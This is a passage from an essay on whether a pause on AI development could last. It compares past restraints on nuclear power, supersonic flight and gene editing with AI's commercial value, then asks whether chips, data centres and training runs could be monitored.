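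The nearer targets are much smaller. In the White House's *Reinvigorating the Nuclear Industrial Base* (2025), Trump told the Department of Energy to have ten large reactors under construction by 2030. He also asked for 5 GW of "uprates", changes that let existing reactors produce more power. If the ten reactors were AP1000s, they and the uprates would add about 16 GW, roughly a twentieth of the planned 300 GW. Trump also required the ten reactors to have complete designs, which is sensible because American builders had often had to change a plant's design during construction.

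Trump's main reasons were rivalry with other countries and demand for electricity. His order begins with "a global race to dominate in artificial intelligence" and complains that 87 per cent of the reactors installed worldwide since 2017 use designs from two foreign countries, presumably Russia and China. Technology companies were also asking for more electricity for their data centres, according to *Trump signs orders to revive US leadership in nuclear power*. The change of government mattered less than it may seem, because Joe Biden had already planned to triple American nuclear capacity by 2050. *White House Executive Orders Target Ambitious Nuclear Deployment*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats Trump's goal as a 50 per cent increase on the existing one.

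Trump also wanted faster permits. NTD's *Trump Signs Executive Orders to Boost US Nuclear Industry* reports that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must now decide on licences within 18 months. Utility Dive adds that the NRC must reconsider its strict limits on radiation. Supporters of nuclear power welcomed the orders but warned that staff cuts at the NRC could slow the work. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, criticised the reforms.

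This is a rare attempt to reverse the tightening of regulation. Quicker decisions would remove one source of delay, but they would not prevent builders' mistakes like those at Vogtle, or the weak demand and high interest rates that helped end the reactor orders of the 1970s.

The most advanced American revival is the restart of Palisades, an 805-megawatt nuclear plant in Michigan that opened in 1971. Its owner, Entergy, closed it in May 2022 and passed it to Holtec International for dismantling. Holtec removed the fuel within weeks and soon afterwards decided to restart the plant. It began loading new fuel in August 2026 but stopped in September after one fuel assembly tilted out of position. Engineers designed and built a machine in two weeks to retrieve it. In late October the energy secretary, Chris Wright, said that the plant might restart by the end of November (Carmody and Smith, 2026,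 *Historic Palisades nuclear plant restart may only be weeks away*).

The Palisades nuclear plant had not restarted by 30 November, according to World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026). All 204 fuel assemblies were in place, and the cooling water was still below 93°C. Holtec still had to finish testing the safety systems, heat and pressurise the reactor, start the chain reaction and connect the generator to the grid. Holtec expects the plant to run for at least another 30 years.

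Constellation Energy plans to restart the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, now called Crane, which it closed in 2019 because the reactor was losing money. Microsoft agreed in September 2024 to buy the reactor's output for 20 years, and the Department of Energy lent Constellation $1 billion for the restart in November 2025. Google signed a similar contract in 2025 for the closed Duane Arnold plant in Iowa. The three restarts together would restore a little over 2 GW, less than 1 per cent of what Trump wants to add. Reopening a closed plant is also much easier than reviving construction, because the expensive part already exists.

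Other contracts between technology companies and the nuclear industry are further from adding power. In 2025 Meta agreed to buy the output of the Clinton reactor in Illinois, which was already running. Google and Amazon have backed small reactors from Kairos Power and X-energy, but neither design has yet run commercially. So far, technology companies have mostly bought electricity that has yet to be generated.

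In mid-2025 about half of the sixty or so nuclear reactors under construction worldwide were in China. Russia's state nuclear company was building many of the others, including four in Turkey and four in Egypt, and the United States had no large reactor under construction. China's government approved at least ten new reactors in each year from 2022 to 2025. In the last week of November 2026, World Nuclear News reported the start of construction on a third unit at Taishan and progress on a fourth at Zhangzhou. China's construction can hardly count as a comeback, since China had kept building while the United States stalled.

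Several governments have changed their minds about nuclear power. Belgium's parliament repealed its phase-out law in May 2025. That year Italy's cabinet backed a bill to allow nuclear power again, after two referendums against it. Japan dropped its stated aim of relying on nuclear power as little as possible, and in January 2026 the company that owned the Fukushima plant restarted a reactor, its first restart since the accident.

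Not every government has returned to nuclear power. Taiwan closed its last reactor in May 2025. Three months later, about three-quarters of voters in a referendum favoured restarting it, but turnout was too low for the result to count. Germany began dismantling its reactors after closing them, so bringing nuclear power back there would require much more than changing the law.

New demand is probably the strongest force behind the revival, but it is also the least certain to last. American electricity use had hardly grown for about fifteen years before data centres began to push it up. The reactor orders of the early 1970s also rested on forecasts of rapid growth, which proved wrong. Today, by contrast, a 20-year contract with Microsoft protects a plant's owner from a fall in demand. A reactor not yet under construction has that protection only if a buyer signs a contract for its power first.

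### Supersonic flight: a proposed rule and an unbuilt airliner

On 6 June 2025 Trump ordered the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to repeal its 1973 ban on supersonic flight over land within 180 days. He blamed "outdated and overly restrictive regulations" for ceding leadership to foreign adversaries (White House, *Leading the World in Supersonic Flight*, 2025), though no country was selling a supersonic airliner at the time. He also told the FAA to write a lasting noise standard by 6 June 2027.

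The 180 days ran out in early December 2025. The FAA issued its proposal on 2 July 2026, according to *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The 1973 rule stays in force until the agency issues a final replacement. Even a president who wants a rule gone has to let the regulator draft a new rule, publish its reasons and invite comments.

The FAA proposes to limit the sonic boom instead of the speed. The boom could not raise air pressure at the ground by more than 0.11 pounds per square foot, about an eighteenth of the 1.94 that Concorde produced. An airline would have to show the agency, by measurement or modelling, that its flights would stay below the limit, and could then fly without asking permission for each route. The FAA based the limit partly on a study of faint "secondary" booms from Concorde, which people in New England heard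 after the upper atmosphere bent the sound back down.

An aircraft can already meet this limit by a method called Mach cutoff. Sound travels faster in warm air than in cold air, and air near the ground is usually warmer than air at cruising height. A shock wave therefore bends upwards as it descends, and if the aircraft is only slightly supersonic, the wave turns back before it reaches the ground. In still air, this works as long as the aircraft flies slower than the speed of sound at ground level. The speed of sound varies with the square root of the absolute temperature, so for typical temperatures of 288 kelvin at the ground and 217 kelvin at cruising height, the highest speed at which the method works is √(288/217), or about Mach 1.15.

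Below that speed, people on the ground hear a low rumble that NASA, the American space and aeronautics agency, has compared to background street noise. Boom Supersonic demonstrated the method on 10 February 2025 with a small test aircraft called XB-1. The company then retired the aircraft to concentrate on its airliner (Wicho, 2025, *Boom Supersonic retira el demostrador XB-1 tras su segundo vuelo supersónico*).

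The gain for passengers would be modest. Ignoring wind, climb and descent, a 2,475-mile flight from New York to Los Angeles takes about 4 hours 25 minutes at Mach 0.85, and would take about 3 hours 15 minutes at Mach 1.15. At Mach 1.7, the speed Boom plans for flights over the sea, it would take a little over 2 hours. So the proposed rule would allow about half the time saving possible at Mach 1.7.

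The other way to soften a boom is to change the shape of the aircraft. The nose, cockpit, wings and engines each create a shock wave, and on the way down these waves merge into two strong ones, which people hear as a boom. NASA's experimental X-59 has a very long, thin nose and a body designed to keep the waves apart and similar in strength, so they reach the ground as a series of small pressure changes. NASA hopes people will hear only a thump. The X-59 first flew in October 2025, and NASA's *Supersonic!* (2026) dates its first supersonic flight to 5 June 2026. A week later it reached Mach 1.4 at 55,000 feet, the speed and altitude it was designed for, according to Aviation Week's *NASA X-59 Flies At Mach 1.4 'Mission Conditions'* (2026).

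These flights did not show that the design is quiet. On the first, the booms from an accompanying F-15 fighter drowned out any sound from the X-59 (Hatfield, 2026, *NASA's X-59 Aircraft Flies Supersonic for First Time*). NASA plans eventually to fly the X-59 over several American towns, ask residents what they heard and pass the results to regulators, much like the Oklahoma City experiment but with an aircraft designed to be quieter.

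The FAA's proposal would not permit the thump, because it excludes any low-boom design that exceeds 0.11 pounds per square foot. The agency says the technology needs more research. The 1973 rule probably held back the quiet business jet more than any other aircraft, and under the new rule it would still be illegal at full speed. The International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets worldwide standards, does not expect to finish a standard for low booms before 2031.

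The FAA also has not yet decided how loud supersonic aircraft may be near airports, so it does not expect this rule alone to lead anyone to apply for certification of a new model. The only savings it could quantify, about $2.4 million, come from processing fewer special permits. It held listening sessions with manufacturers and trade associations in August 2025, but residents could comment only after it published the proposal.

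Boom Supersonic's planned airliner, Overture, would carry 60 to 80 passengers at Mach 1.7. Boom's *Boom Fact Sheet* (2025) lists 130 orders and pre-orders. United Airlines has bought 15 aircraft and taken options on 35 more, according to *Message from Founder and CEO Blake Scholl*. American Airlines agreed to buy 20 with options on 40, and Japan Airlines has pre-ordered up to 20. The United and American purchases total 35, and airlines can still back out if the aircraft disappoints them. Most of the options that airlines held on Concorde never became orders.

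The engine is the largest technical problem. The XB-1 flew on existing military engines, which are far too small for an airliner. Boom decided to design its own engine after Rolls-Royce left the project in 2022. It first fired a prototype of the engine's core, the part that compresses and burns the air, in November 2026, according to *Boom Supersonic Fires Prototype Engine Core for First Time* (Ryan, 2026).

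The same core will also drive a 42-megawatt gas turbine for AI data centres. Blake Scholl, the head of Boom Supersonic, writes in *AI Needs More Power Than the Grid Can Deliver* that "AI won't wait for us to fix the grid" and that turbine sales will pay for the airliner. Aerospace America reported that Boom has $1.2 billion in turbine orders and hopes to ship the first five by the end of 2027. The largest customer, the data-centre company Crusoe, has ordered 1.21 GW, or about 29 turbines.

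Opinions differ on whether the turbines help the airliner or replace it. Slashdot's *Supersonic Airliner In Doubt As Company Shifts to Powering AI Data Centers* (2026) describes growing doubts about Boom's plan to launch Overture by 2029. United CEO Scott Kirby said in October 2026 that this was "not going to happen in '29" (EconoTimes, *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic's Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target*, 2026). He has also put the chance of Boom flying at all at 50/50, while the aviation analyst Richard Aboulafia says it will never happen (Yahoo Finance, *United Airlines CEO Sets Boom Overture Odds At 50-50*). Kirby's estimate deserves some weight because he is a customer with reason to want the aircraft.

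According to the travel blog View from the Wing, changing the overland rule would not solve the problems of engines, certification, airport noise, the economics of a small fleet, or finding enough routes with passengers who will pay for speed. Pan Am would have recognized most of these problems in 1973.

### Gene editing: easier rules for crops, but not for embryos

The rules for editing crops and human embryos have moved very differently, though news reports sometimes treat looser gene-editing rules as a single trend. Europe's restrictions on genetically modified crops mainly concerned plants with genes from other species. Editing tools such as CRISPR can make small changes to a plant's own DNA that ordinary breeding might also have produced. In 2018 the European Union's highest court ruled that the old restrictions covered gene-edited plants too.

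England left that system with Brexit. Its Genetic Technology (Precision Breeding) Act of 2023 created lighter rules for plants whose genetic changes could have arisen naturally or through traditional breeding, and the regulations took effect in November 2025. The Act also covers animals, but these first regulations cover only plants, and they do not apply in Scotland or Wales.

The European Union took a similar step a month later, when negotiators for its governments and parliament provisionally agreed to treat many edited plants much like conventional ones. They excluded plants edited to tolerate herbicides from this lighter treatment. Plants with foreign genes stay under the old rules in both England and the EU. So most of the original restraint has survived, but gene editing has let breeders avoid part of it.

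No country has clearly changed its law to allow a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo. South Africa has come closest. In May 2024 its health department published new research ethics guidelines that set conditions for heritable editing, including a medical justification, long-term monitoring of the children and compliance with the law. Françoise Baylis, who led the survey of 106 countries, was among the critics who said the guidelines appeared to allow what most of the world forbids.

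The dispute is over whether South Africa's National Health Act, which prohibits manipulating the genetic material of human embryos "for the purpose of the reproductive cloning of a human being", also bans heritable editing. Some lawyers think it does, which would mean that the guidelines set conditions for doing something that is a crime. Others think the wording covers only cloning, so heritable editing was never clearly illegal there. Guidelines cannot override a statute, so a court or the parliament would have to settle the question. Nobody is known to have tried to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo in South Africa.

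Two American companies founded in 2025, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, set out to develop embryo editing to prevent inherited disease. Preventive raised about $30 million and said it would first study whether the method could be made safe. Since 2015, Congress has used its annual spending law to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial that would involve a pregnancy with an edited embryo. The provision lapses unless Congress renews it, so a company could wait until Congress leaves it out.

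In May 2025 three cell and gene therapy organisations called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing, twice the length that Emmanuelle Charpentier and her colleagues had suggested in 2019. They were the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, which represents companies. Their members treat patients by editing body cells, which the moratorium would not affect, and a scandal over edited babies could damage their business. That does not make them wrong about the danger, but it means the industry closest to the technology had a commercial reason to hold it back, which the makers of reactors and airliners never had.

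Companies have announced plans for embryo editing and raised money from investors, but none has sold a treatment. The only children known to have been born from edited embryos are still the three from He Jiankui's experiment.

### How long the restraints lasted

The length of each restraint depends on the starting date used. The table counts from the first formal stop or, where there was none, from when people could have gone ahead but did not.

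| Restraint | Began | Position in late 2026 | Length | What ended or weakened it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA moratorium | 1974 | Ended in 1975 | 7 months | Safer laboratory methods |
| American reactor starts | 1978 | Resumed in 2013 with Vogtle and its twin project | 35 years | Federal loans and tax credits |
| Italian nuclear power | 1990 | No working plant | 36 years so far | Change of government, energy prices |
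| American ban on supersonic flight over land | 1973 | Repeal proposed | 53 years so far | Better technology, rivalry, a presidential order |
| Supersonic passenger flights | 2003 | None | 23 years so far | Nothing yet |
| European restrictions on modified crops | Late 1990s | Mostly in place, eased for edited plants | Nearly 30 years so far | Better technology, Brexit |
| CFC production in rich countries | 1996 | Still ended | 30 years so far | Nothing |
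| Heritable editing | 2015 | One known breach | 11 years so far | Start-ups and investors are testing it |
| Human cloning | 2013 | No credible case | 13 years so far | Nothing |

Most of these restraints are still in force, so their average length so far understates how long they will last. But people remember many of them because they lasted, so a new restraint might well be shorter.

Restraints on genetically engineered crops and supersonic flight weakened because plant breeders and aircraft designers found versions of the technology that avoided the original objection, or seemed to. Regulators could then relax a rule without giving up its purpose. England still restricts plants with foreign genes, and the FAA still intends to keep loud sonic booms from reaching the ground.

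Nuclear power is a different case, because reactors themselves have changed much less. Buyers wanted steady electricity enough to sign contracts lasting decades, and the government became more willing to accept the old costs and risks. If demand can end a restraint without any improvement in safety, it is the more worrying cause for anyone who wants a restraint to last until a technology is safe.

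Rivalry is prominent in Trump's orders on both nuclear reactors and supersonic flight, but its effect is harder to see. Chinese and Russian companies had led the world in reactor construction for years before the US set its new targets. The rivals in the supersonic order were mostly hypothetical. Rivalry probably helped officials justify decisions they already wanted to make for other reasons.

### Do these returns count against a pause?

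These cases offer support for the view that restraint only delays a technology. Under Andy Grove's later law, technology gets round legal barriers, and breeders have done roughly that with edited crops. The revival of closed reactors fits the view even better. Microsoft signed its contract for Crane in 2024, and within a year the president had told the NRC to speed up its licensing. Restraint had seemed solid for decades while few companies wanted new reactors, and it weakened soon after rich customers began to want them.

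Little has actually returned, which counts against this reading. Supersonic passenger flights have not resumed, and the FAA's proposal would not give Boom an engine or a market. The American nuclear revival consists so far of one fuelled reactor that is not yet running, plus contracts and targets. There is no sign of cloned people or of a return to CFC refrigerators. A prediction that these technologies will arrive one day cannot be proved wrong if it has no date, and Richard Seed's claim that someone would clone a human has the same weakness.

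Advocates of a pause can accept the same record and draw the opposite lesson, because a moratorium needs to last only until its conditions are met. Katja Grace, who values delays of a definite length, would consider 35 years without a successful new reactor project, or half a century without sonic booms over American towns, a great deal of time.

The supersonic rule is the best example for this side. In 1973 the FAA left open the possibility of flights without a boom at the surface. NASA and the company Boom later showed that such flights were possible, and the agency now proposes to allow them routinely. That looks like a moratorium whose condition has been met, though the process was slow and untidy, since the FAA proposed a replacement rule only after a president ordered it to.

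During the decades of the nuclear stall, American companies did not develop a cheaper reactor, and they lost much of the experience they already had. A delay is useful only if somebody works during it on the problem that caused it, and for much of the nuclear stall few people had a reason to do that work.

The two readings also suit different policies. Several restraints have lasted longer than the ten or twenty years someone might want for making a technology safe. The evidence that a permanent ban would last is much weaker, because even the 1973 rule, which was cheap to enforce and popular with the people it protected, is now on its way to being replaced. Supporters of limits on heritable editing already disagree about how long the limits should last. Marcy Darnovsky hopes for a permanent agreement to give it up, while the gene-therapy organisations have asked only for a ten-year pause.

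## Does AI's commercial value set it apart?

There was little demand for cloned babies, and Concorde lost money. Critics of a pause can argue that many restraints lasted because people gave up so little. AI companies already have paying customers for each model they build, and those customers may use it to speed up every other kind of work. If so, past restraint with other technologies is weak evidence of whether people would do without AI.

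### Electricity in 1880

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, a start-up whose goal is to automate the whole economy, compares pausing AI today with pausing electricity in 1880. Advocates of a pause often say they favour technology in general and make an exception only for AI. Barnett thinks this will sound less credible as AI accounts for more economic growth. Simple growth models predict that AI able to replace human workers would raise growth rates tenfold or more, and most invention would then depend on it. Stopping electricity, which was also a single technology, would have held back most of the others.

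In 1880 electricity added almost nothing to output, and Thomas Edison's first power station in New York was still two years from opening. Anyone who measured electricity's value then would have concluded that a pause would do almost no economic harm. So if AI's measured benefits are small today, that is weak evidence that they will stay small.

The comparison is less helpful on risk, since people in 1880 did not think a larger generator might kill everyone. Barnett thinks there is a small but credible risk that AI will cause human extinction. He also expects AI systems to matter morally, so he thinks human extinction would not end everything of value. Many advocates of a pause would reject trading a risk of extinction for growth, even if they accepted his growth forecast.

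*The future of AI is already written*, a 2025 post by Mechanize that Drago quotes at length in *Technocalvinism*, argues more generally that when a technology offers quick and overwhelming advantages, "efforts to prevent its development will fail". The company's founders accept that governments have restrained nuclear energy, but say this was easy because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectric power do the same job for nearly the same price. They think nuclear weapons are a better test, since nothing else is nearly as powerful and many countries built them. They expect AI to raise productivity in almost every kind of work, so they think a country that refused it would soon fall far behind.

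Substitutes do explain several of the earlier cases. Airlines could buy the Boeing 747 instead of Concorde, and refrigerator makers could switch to new chemicals. Countries that gave up nuclear weapons often had a nuclear-armed protector instead. But substitutes don't explain every country's decision. Sweden belonged to no military alliance and never built the bomb, and South Africa dismantled six finished weapons. Mechanize also concedes that people may be able to delay such a technology or regulate its use, which is all a moratorium requires.

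### What investors expect and what economists can measure

Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. The offering raised $81 billion, the most on record, according to *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* (Ortutay, 2026). The shares closed their first day 17 per cent above the offer price, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, according to *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (ABC News, 2026).

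Anthropic is still unprofitable under standard accounting rules and owes $6.2 billion. Ortutay reports that leases and other deals also commit it to spending $900 billion on computing in the coming years, including $70 billion in the next 12 months. About $79 billion of the share sale went to the company, before fees, which would pay for a little over a year of those commitments.

Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* gives a projection by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that companies across the industry will spend $10.3 trillion on data centres, chips and power between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.63 per cent of American output a year. That is a larger share of the economy than the railway, motorway or telecommunications booms took.

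The results so far are much smaller. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane et al., 2026), a study by Federal Reserve staff, found that companies producing AI models had grown extremely fast and now account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output. But most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Its effects on jobs and productivity appeared small, and the study attributes the recent rise in American productivity mostly to causes that predate today's AI.

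In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate how different the American economy would be without the data-centre boom. Building the data centres has raised output by only about 0.3 per cent, because most of the equipment comes from abroad. Rising share prices have made Americans richer and more willing to spend, which brings the total to about 0.6 per cent. He sees possible signs of higher productivity, but calls them "debatable and not large" and leaves them out. His figure therefore measures the spending that AI has caused rather than what AI is worth to the people who use it, and it would be the same if the data centres turned out to be useless.

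### The sums side by side

The table below compares these figures with AI Impacts' estimates for geoengineering and nuclear power. It assumes that American output is $32 trillion a year and that Anthropic's shareholders want a steady return of 7 per cent, so a value of $1.75 trillion requires profits of about $120 billion a year. For Barnett's forecast, it assumes that growth rises from 2 to 20 per cent, and counts only the extra output in the first year. The older estimates are in dollars of a few years ago.

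| Technology | What the figure counts | Billions of dollars a year |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering by one large country | Gain over its present climate policies | 10 |
| American nuclear power in place of coal | Cheaper electricity | 16 |
| American nuclear power in place of coal | Cheaper electricity and less climate damage | 46 |
| AI data centres | Furman's estimate for construction alone | 100 |
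| AI data centres | Furman's estimate including share prices | 190 |
| One AI company | Profits that would justify Anthropic's first-day value | 120 |
| AI that can replace workers | Barnett's growth forecast, first year | 5,800 |

The nuclear rows leave out the 20,000 deaths a year that AI Impacts thinks nuclear power would prevent if it replaced coal. If each life is worth $10 million, a little less than American agencies assume, preventing those deaths would add $200 billion a year to the value of nuclear power. With that included, the United States may have given up more by letting nuclear power stall than the AI boom has so far added to its output.

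That does not mean AI would be as easy to give up. Much of the benefit of nuclear power was cleaner air, which nobody could sell, whereas Anthropic's owners expect to make money. The gain they hope for is roughly ten times the private gain in the geoengineering or nuclear case. AI does stand apart on the second of the five tests, which is what the people deciding expect to gain.

Barnett's figure is much larger than the rest, but it depends on AI that doesn't exist yet and on growth models that nobody has been able to test at such high growth rates.

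### Technologies that pay nothing until they are finished

In an essay for Verfassungsblog, Matthijs Maas lists features that made technologies easier to restrain. The first is a long development path with an uncertain payoff and no profitable uses along the way. Such a project usually depends on a single sponsor's budget. Each year the sponsor has to decide whether the possible payoff justifies the cost, and it can stop without losing income or disappointing customers. The Strategic Computing Initiative, the American project for "machines that think", was one example.

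AI research once met this condition, at least partly. Drago points out that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began as a non-profit with a billion-dollar pledge from donors who expected no return. Google published the design that today's language models are based on, though he thinks it could have made more money by keeping it secret. A few funders could probably have slowed the field at that stage.

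They have much less power to do so now, because every model brings in sales and helps persuade investors to pay for the next one. A company that stopped building new models would risk losing customers to a rival that carried on, and it would still owe money for data centres it had already ordered. Maas's condition therefore no longer holds for AI, even though superintelligence itself is unfinished, because developers can sell the models they build on the way to it.

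Still, those sales do not yet cover the spending, so AI companies depend on investors. If investors lost faith in AI, development could stall, as American reactor building did. But advocates of a pause could not count on the stall lasting, because investors might return before anyone had made AI safer.

Public dislike of a technology is another of Maas's conditions, and commercial success could make AI less popular. In a 2025 article that Drago quotes, Barnett guessed there was a one in three chance that human wages would fall below subsistence level within 20 years. Mechanize expects most people to live well anyway, from investments, government payments or charity. Voters who believed the wage forecast but doubted the payments would come would have a strong reason to support restraint. Ortutay lists growing public hostility to AI among the worries of Anthropic's investors.

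### Can people choose a different kind of AI?

Luke Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing AI models that each serve one person. He calls Mechanize's view "technocalvinism", after the doctrine that God decided in advance who would be saved. He notes that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport. Some historians explain this by the lack of suitable animals to pull carts, but he replies that people could have pushed them. The example shows that a society can ignore an efficient technology, but it is weaker evidence about modern companies, which can see and copy what their rivals do.

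Drago's better objection is that Mechanize's claim cannot be refuted, because its founders can always say that an abandoned technology must not have offered a decisive advantage. To meet this objection, Mechanize would have to define "decisive" beforehand. It comes close to doing so for nuclear weapons, where the record is mixed.

His own plan is to steer investment towards AI that helps people do their jobs rather than AI that replaces them. His model is renewable energy, which governments subsidised before it could compete and which became cheaper as companies built more. He thinks AI that assists workers could also improve quickly, because it has more potential customers than AI that replaces them. He admits he cannot guarantee this.

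Something like this seems necessary for any lasting restraint on a valuable technology, but DuPont's experience with CFCs suggests that companies may need the prospect of a ban to develop a substitute. Drago's plan also does not require a pause, so advocates of a pause could adopt it only as an addition to one.

Anthony Aguirre's *Keep The Future Human* would restrict AI systems that act on their own and offer human-directed AI as a substitute. It would allow even quite general and powerful systems if people stay closely involved and make the key decisions. Systems that act on their own would need a guarantee limiting what they can do, with a justified numerical estimate of the chance of failure. The site describes most current AI as already under human direction. That description fits a chatbot that answers questions better than an agent that carries out long tasks alone, and customers may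 pay more for the agent.

### Penicillin and the strength of economic forces

Grace doubts that economic forces are as powerful as the objection assumes, and calls them "feebler than commonly thought". Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. She estimates that bacterial illness killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930, and at that rate it killed more than 3 million during the delay. Penicillin could not have saved all of them, since it does not work against tuberculosis, but it would have been enormously valuable.

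Part of the delay was technical. Chemists who tried to purify penicillin in the early 1930s found that it broke down easily. Grace's point still holds, because a larger effort might have solved the problem sooner, and nobody paid for one. Her example shows that great value is not enough to get a technology built quickly.

But penicillin lacked investors, while AI has more than almost any technology in history. Penicillin was also delayed by neglect rather than deliberate restraint, so its history cannot show that people could restrain a technology that companies are already spending trillions of dollars to develop.

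Grace makes a related point that applies better to AI. She thinks people treat the commercial incentive as infinite, so that no penalty could outweigh it. Anthropic's $1.75 trillion is huge but finite, and a law that criminalized further development or withdrew a company's right to operate could outweigh it. She also lists payment as one way to persuade developers to stop. The Montreal Protocol's members paid poorer countries to switch chemicals, though similar payments to AI companies would have to be far larger.

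### A machine that kills its makers

Grace, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares all argue that a superintelligence that killed everyone would be worth nothing to the people who built it. On this view, the investors' figures are wrong because they leave out the chance that the product kills its owners.

Unlike Grace's point about penicillin, this reply depends on accepting the danger. If the chance of disaster were one in a million, it would hardly change the value of the technology. Even someone who thinks the chance is substantial may have a reason to continue if others will build superintelligence anyway. Suppose any superintelligence has a probability p of killing everyone, and a company thinks there is a probability q that somebody else will build one if it stops. By stopping, the company lowers the risk to everyone by p(1 − q), which is only 2 percentage points if p is 20 per cent and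 q is 90 per cent. The company would give up a possible fortune and still face an 18 per cent chance of disaster.

Mechanize uses the same reasoning about automation when it writes that "the only real choice is whether to hasten this technological revolution ourselves". If every company believes this, they may all continue towards an outcome that none of them wants. But if a treaty or law reliably stopped everyone else, q would fall to nearly zero, and stopping would spare the company the full 20 points of risk. The argument that deadly AI is worthless is therefore a much stronger reason for all the builders to stop together than for one of them to stop alone.

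### What the next models would add

A pause would usually leave present systems in use, so it would give up only the extra value that more capable systems would have added. This argument holds even for people who doubt that AI is dangerous. Carollo and colleagues found that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, so many businesses would still be learning to use today's models during a pause. AI companies could go on selling those models without fear that a rival would release a better one.

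Barnett's forecast is harder to answer this way, because almost all of the $5.8 trillion comes from systems that can replace workers across the economy. If he is right, a pause would forbid the most valuable part of AI. The same abilities would probably make those systems more dangerous, so advocates of a pause cannot easily claim that the next models are too powerful to build but would have little economic value. If governments enforced the pause by limiting the supply of chips, running present models and training robots would also cost more.

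The short-term cost to the whole economy looks manageable. Furman says that if the data-centre boom ended and AI share prices lost their gains, the effect would be roughly the reverse of his estimate, but faster. American output would fall by about 0.6 per cent, less than a third of a normal year's growth. Shareholders, lenders and builders would bear most of the losses, and would have strong reasons to fight a decision to pause. If companies build what Van Nieuwerburgh projects, these groups will grow and have more to lose each year until 2032.

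## Are AI's inputs too widespread to control?

People will try harder to get around any limit on AI as it becomes more valuable. Governments can still enforce a limit if everyone building the technology needs something scarce that officials can monitor or withhold. Supporters of a pause think advanced AI has several such inputs. Critics reply that builders can get these inputs despite controls, and need less of them every year.

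### What it takes to build a frontier model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes progress in frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, to processing power (compute), algorithms and data. Compute requires chips, data centres and electricity, and better algorithms require skilled people. Some of these inputs come from one or two companies, while others are available almost anywhere.

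Advanced chips are the most concentrated input. Miotti points out that one Dutch company, ASML, builds all the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips. Both stages of production are chokepoints, meaning they have so few suppliers that regulating those suppliers regulates everyone downstream. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett adds that the fast memory in AI chips also comes from a handful of suppliers, and that new ways of making chips have taken decades to mature. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and is not the Matthew Barnett who co-founded Mechanize.

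Miotti also lists Nvidia, the American company that designs most cutting-edge AI chips, but design is a weaker chokepoint. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Who owns the world's compute?* that Google holds about 25 per cent of all AI compute sold since 2022. About three-quarters of that, or nearly a fifth of the total, comes from chips Google designed itself. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* attributes the large majority of the world's AI compute to five chip designers, one of which, Huawei, is Chinese. American limits on Nvidia's exports don't stop Huawei from selling chips in China.

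Data centres are fairly concentrated, and ownership of AI compute has become more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of it at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that AI companies used most in 2023 and 2024. But smaller countries are buying chips quickly, and Barnett worries more about how many chips are outside the big sites than about what share of the total they make up.

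Every country has electricity, but few sites have enough for the largest AI data centres, which are approaching a gigawatt of demand, about the output of one large nuclear reactor. A government could hardly control AI by rationing electricity, but new gigawatt grid connections help it find large data centres.

Much training data is text from the internet, which is open to anyone, but better data is expensive. Surge AI, which supplies it, had revenue of more than $1 billion in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, according to Epoch AI. A developer can save much of that money through distillation, training a small model on the output of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's abilities with 3 per cent of the training compute.

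Few people can advance frontier AI, and Barnett thinks a government would struggle to recruit them for a secret project without anyone noticing. Their scarcity would offer less protection if AI systems could do the research. Methods are the hardest input to control. Companies keep some secret, but leading companies and small groups still publish research on distributed training, which splits one training run across many sites.

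### Can satellites find a training run?

Miotti argues that the size of this industry makes monitoring possible, because satellites can photograph large data centres. The Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, used free satellite images to follow the construction of a large AI data centre in the United Arab Emirates from 2024 to 2025. Inspectors would also have time to act, because a gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

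Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, replied to Miotti in *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion. He writes that a building full of computers might be mining bitcoin, processing Amazon orders or running video calls, and compares Miotti's inference to assuming that every speedboat off South America is carrying drugs. Kaplan also argues that no test separates today's AI from superintelligence, so a ban would have to stop all related research and take the leading models off the market.

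Kaplan is right that a satellite photograph of a roof does not show what work is done inside. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that even most AI chips probably do not belong to the companies building the most capable models. Most speedboats are innocent too, but coastguards still use sightings to decide which ones to board. Inspectors could use a satellite image in the same way, comparing the site with chip makers' sales records and then visiting it.

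A harder problem for inspectors is telling whether chips are training a new model or running an old one, because both uses need the same chips. Under Barnett's plan, governments would limit training compute and move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres. Devices on the chips would check that nobody was using them for a prohibited training run. He concedes that these devices are still prototypes and would have to withstand tampering by a state. If rivals did not trust the devices, the fallback would be to disconnect the chips and let inspectors check them, which would also stop everyone from using existing models.

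Barnett's plan also answers part of Kaplan's second objection, since it limits a measurable quantity and leaves today's models in use. But Barnett would restrict research that raises general AI abilities, and he thinks any pause longer than a few months would need such restrictions.

### Chips that nobody is tracking

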